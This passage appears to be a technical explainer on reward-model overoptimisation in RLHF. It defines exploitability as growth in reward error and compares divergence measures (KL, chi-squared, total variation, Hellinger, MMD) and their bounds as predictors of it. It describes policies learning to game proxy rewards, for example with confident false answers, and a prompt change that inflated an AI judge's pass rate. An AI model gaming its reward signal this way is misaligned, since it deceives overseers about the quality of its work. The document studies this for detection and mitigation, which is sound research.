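# Which distributional overlap measures track how exploitable a reward model is

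## Reward models, optimisation and what exploitability means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical estimate of how good the response is. Developers fit it to human judgements, then use its scores in place of human ratings because people cannot grade the huge number of responses a training run produces. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant.

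A reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, the quality that people actually want. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the score is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs. A language model trained to raise the score can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates. The true reward then typically rises for a while before falling, a pattern that researchers call overoptimisation. Many of the warning signs they have proposed for it are measures of distance or overlap between probability distributions. Judging those measures requires a definition of what they should predict.

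### Fitting a reward model to preferences

Annotators usually see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard statistical model of such choices, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y). The chance that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

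If two responses have equal rewards, the annotator is equally likely to choose either. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. To train the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻)) over the data, where r̂ is the proxy reward, y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. Minimising this loss raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

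The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes nothing. It also constrains the size of those differences poorly. If annotators always agree about a pair, the loss keeps falling as the two scores move apart, however small the true gap is. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) regard this as a structural flaw of current practice, because the difference between proxy and true reward can grow without limit even when the training loss is at its minimum.

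### Two ways of optimising

In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the weights of the language model, or policy, so that its responses earn a higher proxy reward. The starting point is the reference policy π₀. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

(average proxy reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over the responses that π produces. It penalises the policy for concentrating on responses that the reference policy rarely produces, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope behind this objective, which is that a higher proxy reward will bring a higher true reward while the KL term helps to preserve what the model learned earlier. The KL term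 does not depend on whether the reward model scores a response correctly.

The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂(x, y) / β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.1, one extra point of proxy reward raises a response's odds against another by a factor of about 22,000. Some papers limit the KL divergence instead of penalising it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) maximises average proxy reward subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ K. Varying β in the penalised objective gives the same set of solutions as varying K.

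Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's weights. It can multiply the probability of any response by at most n, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Although this divergence is small, best-of-n can still find rare responses. A response that the reference policy writes once in a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of appearing among a thousand draws, and it will be selected if the reward model overrates it enough.

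### Reward error and exploitability

Reward error is the proxy reward minus the true reward on one response:

e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)

Write ē(π) for the average reward error over the responses that a policy π produces. The exploitability of a reward model, for a given optimiser at a given effort, is the growth in that average:

X(π) = ē(π) − ē(π₀)

Here π is the policy the optimiser reaches at that effort, for example best-of-n at n = 100. Subtracting ē(π₀) removes any error present before optimisation, including a harmless constant. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the same two quantities and cautions that the subtraction is meaningful only if proxy and true reward share a scale. Wahi also advises reporting the two averages separately, since average error can grow while true reward is still improving.

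Other work uses closely related definitions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) shift every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averages zero, then treat the gap between proxy and true scores as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) interprets the gap in the same way.

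A short piece of algebra shows what exploitability depends on. Let w be the density ratio π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). For each prompt w averages 1 under the reference policy, and it follows that

X(π) = covariance of e and w under π₀, averaged over prompts

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding identity for the gain in any reward function at the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. Replacing the reward with the reward error gives the identity used here. The density ratio measures how much optimisation raised or lowered the probability of each response. A divergence such as KL summarises these ratios without accounting for the errors, but exploitability depends on whether the responses with large ratios also have large errors.

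An overlap measure should therefore predict both how much reward error an optimiser will find and on which responses. Wahi gives a small example in which distance fails to predict the amount of error. Three responses are equally likely and all have a true reward of 0, but the reward model wrongly gives the second a score of 1, so the average error starts at 0.33. A policy that moves to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 has a KL divergence of 0.28 and an average error of only 0.15. Another policy, which moves to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, has a KL divergence of only 0.013, but its average error rises to 0.40.

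The location of the error also matters, as a five-response example by the same author shows. Two reward models have the same largest error, 0.9, but the first makes it on a response with a reference probability of 0.005 and the second on a response with a probability of 0.5. Best-of-n against the first model raises true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10. Against the second, true reward falls from the start. A policy family that can move only a limited amount ends at a true reward of 0.60 with the first model and 0.04 with the second, so a limit that protects against a rare error may do nothing about a common one.

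### A reward model that is accurate and exploitable

Developers usually grade a reward model by pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the right order. In the table below, the reward model is perfect on three ordinary responses and badly wrong about a rare one. The table adapts a three-response example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026).

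| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B: correct but clumsy | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C: partly wrong | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| D: long, confident and false | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose a tester draws pairs of different responses from the reference policy. The reward model ranks 97% of them correctly, because D hardly ever appears. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

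| n | Proxy reward | True reward | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.652 | 0.642 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.883 | 0.834 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.915 | 0.766 | 0.139 |
| 100 | 0.963 | 0.329 | 0.624 |

By n = 100, optimisation has roughly halved the true reward, while the proxy reward has risen throughout. The KL-regularised optimum also reaches D, but only when the KL penalty is weak, with D overtaking A once β drops below about 0.027.

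A second reward model swaps the scores of B and C and correctly gives D a score of 0. It ranks only about 75% of the same pairs correctly. But best-of-100 sampling against it still returns A almost every time, for a true reward of 0.9, and average error grows by only 0.03.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs are tested. If the tester counted each of the six possible pairs in the table once, the 97% model would score 50%. Razin and colleagues include the choice of pairs in their definition of accuracy, and they warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the benchmark's responses differ from those the policy writes during training.

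Experiments with real models support this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, with similarly accurate models leading to different outcomes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares two kinds of AI judge for creative writing, one that reasons before giving a verdict and one that answers at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but the answer-only judges trained policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) documents a visual reward model whose aggregate metrics hid poor performance on the subset of outcomes that optimisation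 amplifies.

### How experiments observe true reward

Exploitability involves true reward, which nobody can read off directly. Researchers have three main substitutes.

The most common substitute for human labels is a "gold" reward model, which Gao and colleagues introduced to avoid the cost of collecting them. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from this set. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Recent versions are larger. Aouad and colleagues, for example, use a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is larger than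 the proxies to reflect the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

The method gives a "true" reward for every response, but that reward comes from another neural network. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident nonsense, the experiment does not detect the error. The gold model may also be unreliable on the strange responses that hard optimisation produces. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator on Reddit votes, and it agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time, but those votes were on stories written by people. The researchers state that this agreement does not establish the evaluator's reliability on text that a policy writes after optimisation, and a limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive overall.

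When answers can be checked, no second network is needed to supply the true reward. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-n with 14 existing reward models on mathematics problems and used the correctness of the selected answer as true reward. Their degree of overoptimisation is the area between the fitted proxy and true reward curves, divided by the area under the true reward curve. Because it takes the absolute difference, it counts underrating as well as overrating, whereas exploitability as defined above counts only overrating. The approach is limited because a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning, and most of what people ask of an assistant has no answer key.

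Human and AI judges cover the rest. For *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, LMArena, which runs a public website for comparing chatbots, tuned one 8-billion-parameter model with nine different reward models and collected 12,190 user votes on the results. Votes are the closest of these substitutes to what people want, but they are slow to gather and rank whole models rather than measuring the reward error on individual responses. AI judges are practical to run on every response, but an optimiser can exploit them too. Wahi describes a production system in which a prompt change raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting wording that the judge scored highly, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

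### Two meanings of overlap

Papers on reward models use "overlap" for two different comparisons. The first, response overlap, is how much probability the optimised policy puts on responses like those in the reward model's training data. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the training data barely covered, where the proxy reward becomes unreliable. The KL penalty affects response overlap indirectly, by keeping the policy near the reference policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that annotators often compare responses sampled from the reference policy, so a policy that stays near the reference also stays near the reward model's training data. This link is weaker when the compared responses came from other models.

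Score overlap is the overlap between distributions of reward scores. In *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for evaluating uncertainty estimates, the reward model gives each response an interval of plausible scores, and a preference between two responses counts as confident only if their intervals do not overlap. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) instead compares the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, on the grounds that comparing averages misses discrepancies among the highest rewards.

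The two kinds of overlap can differ completely. In the four-response table, the reference policy almost never produces D, so response overlap is poor for any policy that favours D. But D's score of 1.0 is close to A's 0.9, so modest intervals around those scores would overlap.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, when many reward models would fit the comparisons equally well but disagree about a new response. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inconsistent labels, since two annotators may differ, or one may choose differently on another day. More data of the same kind will not remove this uncertainty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that human preferences are not a single deterministic function.

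For a single comparison, the variance of the label is exactly the sum of an epistemic part, which is the variance of the predicted probability p across the plausible reward models, and an aleatoric part, which is the average of p(1 − p). If two equally plausible reward models put the chance of y₁ winning at 0.9 and 0.1, the epistemic part is 0.16 and the aleatoric part is 0.09. If both models put it at 0.5, the parts are 0 and 0.25. The total is 0.25 in both cases, but more labels would help much only in the first.

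*RewardUQ* spells out the usual Bradley-Terry assumption that each response has one fixed true score. All aleatoric uncertainty is then in the annotator's choice, and any uncertainty about the score is epistemic. Some researchers instead treat the score as random, in which case a wide spread of predicted scores can reflect disputed labels as well as missing data. Gold-model experiments often leave out aleatoric uncertainty. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, while Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula.

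Reward error can be large even when both kinds of uncertainty are small. If annotators consistently favour longer answers, every reward model trained on enough of their data will learn the same preference, and an optimiser can exploit it without reaching outputs where uncertainty is high.

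## The measures and how each treats rare events

Most overlap measures summarise only the density ratios w = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), not the reward errors. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to very large ratios, so their values for a policy that has learned a rare exploit can differ by several orders of magnitude.

This section uses one example throughout. For a single prompt, the reference policy generates an exploit, a response that the reward model badly overrates, with probability 0.000001. The optimised policy generates it with probability 0.01 and scales down the probability of every other response by the same factor. The density ratio is then 10,000 for the exploit and about 0.99 for all other responses.

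### Tail sensitivity

Many of the measures are f-divergences, which share one form:

D(π ‖ π₀) = average of f(w) under π₀

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative. Adding a multiple of w − 1 to f does not change the divergence, because w averages 1 under the reference policy (Sason and Verdú, 2015, *f-Divergence Inequalities*). The versions of f below all have their minimum at w = 1, which makes them easier to compare.

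A response whose probability moves from q to p adds q · f(p/q) to the average. Writing w for p/q, this contribution equals p · f(w)/w. Suppose p stays at 0.01 while q shrinks towards zero. If f(w)/w approaches a constant, the contribution stays bounded however small q gets. If f(w)/w keeps growing, so does the contribution, and tail sensitivity is how fast it grows.

The table orders the measures roughly from least to most sensitive. Its last column repeats the example with an exploit that is a million times rarer under the reference policy but just as common after optimisation. Logarithms are natural, so KL is measured in nats.

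| Measure | f(w) | f(w)/w for large w | Exploit starts at 10⁻⁶ | Exploit starts at 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | abs(w − 1) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | (√w − 1)² / 2 | 0.5 | 0.0049 | 0.0050 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | [w log w − (1 + w) log((1 + w)/2)] / 2 | 0.35 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| KL(π₀ ‖ π) | w − 1 − log w | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KL(π ‖ π₀) | w log w − w + 1 | grows like log w | 0.082 | 0.220 |
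| Chi-squared | (w − 1)² | grows like w | 100 | 100,000,000 |
| Maximum density ratio | not an average | – | 10,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

All these values would be the same if the rare response were an unusually good answer instead of an exploit.

### Measures with a ceiling

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each response, which is 0.009999 in the example. The overlap coefficient adds up the smaller of the two probabilities for each response. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) shows that it equals 1 minus the total variation. In the example, it is about 0.99.

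Total variation depends only on how much probability moved. It is 0.01 if optimisation raises the frequency of a common opening phrase from 50% to 51%, which is a 2% relative increase. It is also about 0.01 if optimisation raises the probability of a rare response from 0.0001% to 1%, which is a 10,000-fold increase.

The Bhattacharyya coefficient is the sum of √(π(y) π₀(y)) over responses. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no responses in common. The exploit adds only √(0.01 × 0.000001) = 0.0001 to the total of 0.995. The squared Hellinger distance is 1 minus this coefficient, about 0.0049, and its square root, the Hellinger distance, is 0.07. Some papers double the squared distance or the total variation, so comparing published values requires checking their definitions.

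Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the two policies' KL divergences from an even mixture of them. Neither policy can give a response more than twice the probability that the mixture gives it, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The exploit raises it to only 0.0035.

### KL in its two directions

KL(π ‖ π₀), the direction RLHF normally penalises, averages log w over the optimised policy's own responses. The exploit contributes 0.01 × log 10,000 = 0.092, and the slightly lower probability of other responses subtracts about 0.010, for a total of 0.082. Making the exploit a million times rarer under π₀ would less than triple that total.

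A policy that makes a harmless change, such as shifting an even choice between two styles to 70–30, can have the same KL of 0.082. Its total variation is twenty times that of the exploit policy, but its chi-squared divergence is only 0.16 and its largest ratio is only 1.4. A developer who monitors KL alone could not tell the two policies apart.

KL(π₀ ‖ π) averages −log w over the reference policy's responses. The exploit barely affects this average because the reference policy almost never produces it. The divergence grows when optimisation suppresses previously common responses, and it is infinite if the optimised policy never produces a response that the reference policy sometimes produces. It therefore measures lost variety more than newly found exploits.

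### Chi-squared, the maximum ratio and the Rényi family

Chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy, which equals the average of w under the optimised policy, minus 1. The exploit contributes 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the average of w, and everything else contributes about 0.98, so the divergence is about 99.98.

The same average without the subtraction is a common coverage coefficient, a measure of how well one policy covers another. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) define it this way in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* The coefficient for the reference policy's coverage of the exploit policy is about 101. Other work uses the maximum density ratio, which is the largest ratio for any response, regardless of how often the optimised policy produces it. Both quantities appear in guarantees about reward error. Huang and colleagues also note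 that a language model's final layer gives every response some positive probability, so in practice both quantities are finite, although they can be extremely large.

Rényi divergence connects most of these measures through a single parameter, the order α:

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = log(average of w^α under π₀) / (α − 1)

van Erven and Harremoës (2012) collect its properties in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. Order ½ is −2 times the logarithm of the Bhattacharyya coefficient. As α approaches 1 the divergence becomes KL(π ‖ π₀). Order 2 is log(1 + chi-squared), and infinite order is the logarithm of the maximum ratio. The divergence never falls as the order rises, and for the exploit these four orders give 0.0099, 0.082, 4.6 and 9.2. Conventions vary here too: *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) uses a version that divides the usual value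 by α.

The spread across Rényi orders shows how unevenly optimisation has changed the probabilities. Suppose a developer keeps only a fixed set of responses with total probability 0.01 under the reference policy, and preserves their relative frequencies. Each remaining response becomes 100 times as likely, and van Erven and Harremoës prove that every order then gives the same value, here log 100 = 4.6. The exploit policy has almost the same order-2 divergence, but its KL divergence is 56 times smaller because 99% of its output has hardly changed.

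### Values for best-of-n

Best-of-n allows exact comparisons, because Mroueh (2024) derives formulas for most of these measures in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The formulas are upper bounds in general, and they are exact when scores are continuous and no two responses share a score. They give the following values, with Hellinger scaled as above and the maximum ratio added:

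| n | Total variation | Squared Hellinger | KL(π ‖ π₀) | Chi-squared | KL(π₀ ‖ π) | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 1.40 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 3.62 | 49 | 94 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 5.91 | 499 | 992 | 1,000 |

When best-of-n sampling goes from n = 100 to n = 1,000, total variation barely rises because it is already near its maximum, while chi-squared grows tenfold. KL(π₀ ‖ π) is large because best-of-n almost never returns low-scoring responses, even when they are common under the reference policy π₀.

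In the exact case, every entry depends only on n, so two reward models with continuous scores give identical values at the same n, even if one is accurate everywhere and the other gives nonsensical responses high scores. For best-of-n, these divergences therefore measure the amount of search, and choosing a more tail-sensitive one does not change that.

### Measures that use distances between responses

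An f-divergence treats responses as unrelated labels. A paraphrase of a good answer and a page of gibberish count equally if their probabilities changed by the same amounts. Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoid this by accounting for how similar responses are, as defined by the researcher.

Wasserstein distance needs a distance between any two responses. One option is the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents texts. It is the smallest average distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. MMD needs a kernel k(y, y′), a function that scores the similarity of two responses. If y and y′ are independent draws from the optimised policy, and z and z′ are independent draws from the reference policy, then

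MMD² = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 · average k(y, z)

*On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) describes Wasserstein distance and MMD as the largest possible difference between a test function's averages under the two distributions. For Wasserstein distance, the test function may change by at most one unit per unit of distance. For MMD, the kernel determines which functions are allowed. Total variation also fits this description, allowing any function between fixed limits, and the paper proves that it is the only non-trivial f-divergence that does.

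In the example, Wasserstein distance is 0.009999 times the average distance from the exploit to the other responses. If that average is 1, the result is about 0.01. It rises to about 1 if the exploit is a bizarre string at distance 100, and may be only 0.001 if the exploit differs from an ordinary answer by one persuasive phrase. The result is nearly the same whether the exploit's starting probability was one in a million or one in a trillion. MMD behaves similarly, but a bounded kernel limits how large it can get. With a kernel that ranges from 0 to 1, MMD in this example is at most about 0.014, however strange the exploit looks.

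Neither measure is tail-sensitive in the sense above, because both depend on how far probability moved, not on how rare the responses it moved to were. How useful they are for finding reward errors depends on whether the chosen distance separates responses the reward model scores correctly from those it gets wrong.

### Inequalities between the measures

Researchers often compute one measure and use an inequality to bound another. Each inequality holds for every pair of distributions, but it can still be useless for a particular pair.

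Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by KL:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

For the common phrase that moves from 50% to 51%, KL is 0.0002 and the KL-based bound on total variation is 0.01, which matches the true value to two significant figures. For the exploit, the bound is 0.20, twenty times the true value. When KL is 2 or more, as it is for best-of-20 sampling, the bound is at least 1 and therefore uninformative, because total variation cannot exceed 1.

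The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality remains below 1 at any finite KL:

TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

The proof of the Bretagnolle-Huber bound uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is the average of 1/√w under the optimised policy. Jensen's inequality shows that this average is at least exp(−KL/2), and a high coefficient forces total variation to be low. Pinsker's bound is tighter up to a KL of about 1.59, and Bretagnolle-Huber is tighter above that. Bretagnolle-Huber is of little practical use at large KL. For best-of-1,000, it limits total variation to 0.9986, and the true value is 0.992. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on RLHF with delayed feedback, combines Pinsker's bound with a simpler form of Bretagnolle-Huber, 1 − exp(−KL)/2, which is tighter than Pinsker's above a KL of about 1.63. In the paper's simulations, the combined bound held every time but was about ten times too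 high at small KL.

Hellinger distance bounds total variation from both sides. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a version that, with BC for the Bhattacharyya coefficient, becomes

1 − BC ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − BC²)

These limits always lie between 0 and 1. They are most useful when the distributions are nearly identical or barely overlap, but even then the upper limit can be many times the lower one. For the exploit, total variation lies between 0.0049 and 0.099.

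The inequality that connects KL to chi-squared is

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ log(1 + chi-squared)

The KL divergence is at most log(1 + chi-squared). This bound is exact for the developer who keeps a fixed 1% of responses, because all the surviving ratios are equal. For the exploit, the bound is 4.6, while the true KL is 0.082. A low chi-squared divergence therefore ensures a low KL, but chi-squared can be arbitrarily large even when KL is low.

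Total variation gives no general upper bound on KL. Sason and Verdú point out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while their KL is arbitrarily large. The table's last column shows the start of this pattern. If the reference policy gives every response probability at least η, the guide to Fano's inequality gives the bound KL ≤ 2 TV² / η. But a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has probability about 10⁻³⁰. η can be no larger than that, so the bound is too loose to be useful for whole responses.

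The choice of measure matters mainly when some density ratios are extreme. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that most f-divergences behave like chi-squared when all ratios are close to 1. For the 50-to-51 shift, KL is about half of chi-squared, and squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon are each about an eighth.

### The error of the best classifier

The Bhattacharyya coefficient has a well-known use in classification. Suppose a fair coin decides which policy writes a response, and a classifier must identify the policy from that response alone. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is the Bayes error. The best classifier chooses the policy under which the response is more probable, and for equal odds *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives an exact identity:

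Bayes error = (1 − TV) / 2

For the exploit policy this is 0.495, barely better than guessing. The Bhattacharyya bounds enclose the same quantity:

(1 − √(1 − BC²)) / 2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ BC / 2

The upper bound replaces the smaller of two numbers with their geometric mean, which is never lower. In the example, the lower and upper bounds are 0.450 and 0.498. *Meta learning of bounds on the Bayes classifier error* (2015) derives a more general version with a weighted mean. Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, attribute the bounds' popularity to the coefficient's simple formula for many standard distributions. They propose a different f-divergence whose bounds are always at least as tight for equal odds. In the example, these are 0.465 and 0.497.

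All these bounds concern how well a classifier can identify which policy wrote a response. Its error rate does not depend on whether the response is good or whether the reward model scored it correctly. A Bayes error near 0.5 does not mean that the policies are interchangeable. If a response contains the exploit, there is a 99.99% probability that the optimised policy wrote it. Given 500 independent responses from one policy, a classifier that looks for the exploit misidentifies the policy about 0.35% of the time. A training penalty can instead apply the coefficient to distributions of reward scores, and the bounds then concern telling two responses apart by their scores.

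### Estimating the measures

The log-probability of a response under a language model is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A developer with access to both models can therefore compute w exactly for each sampled response and estimate any f-divergence as an average. To estimate KL(π ‖ π₀), the developer samples responses from the optimised policy and averages log w.

The average is correct in expectation but noisy. In the example, a set of 100 samples contains no exploit 37% of the time. Every sampled ratio is then 0.99 and the estimated KL is −0.010, although true KL is never negative. Reducing the typical error to 10% of the true value takes about 12,500 samples for KL and 10,000 for chi-squared.

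*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) presents an estimator that reduces this noise by using the full next-token distributions, which the models already compute. At each token of a sampled response, it calculates the exact KL between the two models' distributions, then adds up the results. If the first token determines whether a response is the exploit, every sample gives the correct 0.082, including samples without the exploit. The estimate is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average.

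Amini and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, after training it to write positive film reviews. The true KL was about 6.76. With one sample per prompt, the simple average had a standard deviation of 0.16 and their method 0.11. A popular alternative adds 1/w − 1 to each log-ratio, which keeps every term non-negative and should leave the average unchanged. It gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Rare samples of negative reviews caused this, because the original model assigned them high probability and the trained model almost never produced them, which made 1/w enormous.

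Tail-sensitive measures are also hard to estimate from samples. If optimisation raises the probability of a second exploit from 10⁻¹³ to 0.00001, that exploit adds 1,000 to chi-squared and only 0.0002 to KL, yet 10,000 samples from the optimised policy will miss it 90% of the time. When they do, the chi-squared estimate will look stable but be far too low. Likewise, the largest ratio in a sample is only a lower limit on the true maximum. Total variation and the Bhattacharyya coefficient are easier to estimate, because the exploits that a sample misses could have changed them very little.

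Log-probabilities are sometimes unavailable, for example when people wrote part of the reward model's training data. Comparing raw frequencies does not work, because two samples of long responses usually share no identical responses, so the estimated total variation is 1 even if both came from the same policy. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) studies an alternative that rewrites KL, chi-squared, Hellinger and total variation as the maximum of an expression over many functions. A neural network trained only on samples then approximates the best function. But 10,000 samples from the reference policy have only a 1% chance of containing the exploit, so they give almost no evidence about whether its ratio is 10,000 or ten billion.

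Wasserstein distance and MMD need only samples and a way to compare them. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the error of the MMD estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, regardless of dimension. Their guarantee for Wasserstein distance weakens sharply as dimension increases. In a 100-dimensional embedding space, halving the guaranteed error takes about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many samples. MMD is practical by comparison, but with 1,000 samples from each policy its error is around 0.03, which is larger than the maximum of 0.014 that the exploit could add.

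## What each measure guarantees about reward error

None of these measures includes the reward error, so none can bound it alone. To bound the average error under an optimised policy, a developer also needs to know something about the size of the errors under a distribution that is easier to sample, such as the reference policy. A change-of-measure bound combines this information with an overlap measure. The measures differ in what the developer must know about the error.

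For a single prompt, exploitability is

X(π) = sum over responses of (π(y) − π₀(y)) · e(y)

Each bound below comes from limiting this sum, or the average error itself, in a different way.

### Total variation and bounded error

Suppose every error lies between a and b. Subtracting the midpoint (a + b)/2 from every error leaves the sum unchanged, because the probabilities under each policy add up to 1. Each remaining error is at most (b − a)/2 in size, and the absolute differences in probability add up to twice the total variation. It follows that

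X(π) ≤ (b − a) · TV(π, π₀)

If proxy and true reward both lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so the width of its range, b − a, is 2. Total variation for best-of-100 is about 0.95, so the bound allows average error to grow by about 1.9, when the largest possible growth is 2. Many reward models also have no fixed range because, as Mroueh notes, developers usually build them by adding a linear layer to a language model, and that layer's output is unbounded.

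### KL and exponential moments

The KL bound rests on an inequality that carries the names of the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan. Take any function g of the response, and build a new policy π_g by multiplying each reference probability by exp(g) and rescaling. Writing out the definition of KL gives

KL(π ‖ π_g) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − (average of g under π) + log(average of exp(g) under π₀)

KL divergence is never negative, so the average of g under π is at most KL(π ‖ π₀) plus the final logarithm. Now let g be the error minus its reference average, multiplied by a positive number λ, and divide by λ:

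X(π) ≤ [KL(π ‖ π₀) + log(average of exp(λ(e − ē(π₀))) under π₀)] / λ

This inequality holds for every λ > 0, so a developer can use the value that gives the lowest bound. But the average of exp(λ(e − ē(π₀))), called an exponential moment, must be finite for at least one λ. If the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than exponentially, the moment is infinite for every λ > 0 and the inequality gives no bound.

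When the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the logarithm is at most λ²σ²/2 for some σ, and errors of this kind are called sub-Gaussian. The best choice of λ is then √(2 KL)/σ, which gives

X(π) ≤ σ √(2 KL(π ‖ π₀))

Mroueh proves this square-root bound for the gain in a reward function and shows that its form depends only on the reward's tails under the reference policy, so no alignment algorithm can exceed the bound. The same algebra applies to the error. An error between a and b is always sub-Gaussian with σ = (b − a)/2, so the bound becomes (b − a)√(KL/2). Combining the total variation bound with Pinsker's inequality gives the same result.

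### Chi-squared and the root mean squared error

Chi-squared gives a bound with a weaker requirement, which is only that the error has a finite mean square. The average error under one distribution equals the average, under a second distribution, of the density ratio times the error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean square of the density ratio, √(1 + chi-squared), times the root mean square of the error, both taken under the second distribution.

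Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply this argument to the data used to train the reward model. Let D_train be the distribution of prompts and responses in that data, and D_π the distribution that the optimised policy produces in use. Their reward-shift bound is

size of average error under D_π ≤ √(1 + χ²(D_π ‖ D_train)) · √(average of e² under D_train)

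The bound on reward error is the product of a coverage coefficient and the root mean squared training error. The coefficient determines how much that error can grow when the policy moves away from the training data. The bound requires D_train to give nonzero probability to everything the policy produces. Any KL penalty cancels because it is the same under the proxy and true rewards.

Tang and colleagues then split the coverage coefficient into two parts:

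√(1 + χ²(D_π ‖ D_train)) ≤ C_prompt · C_policy

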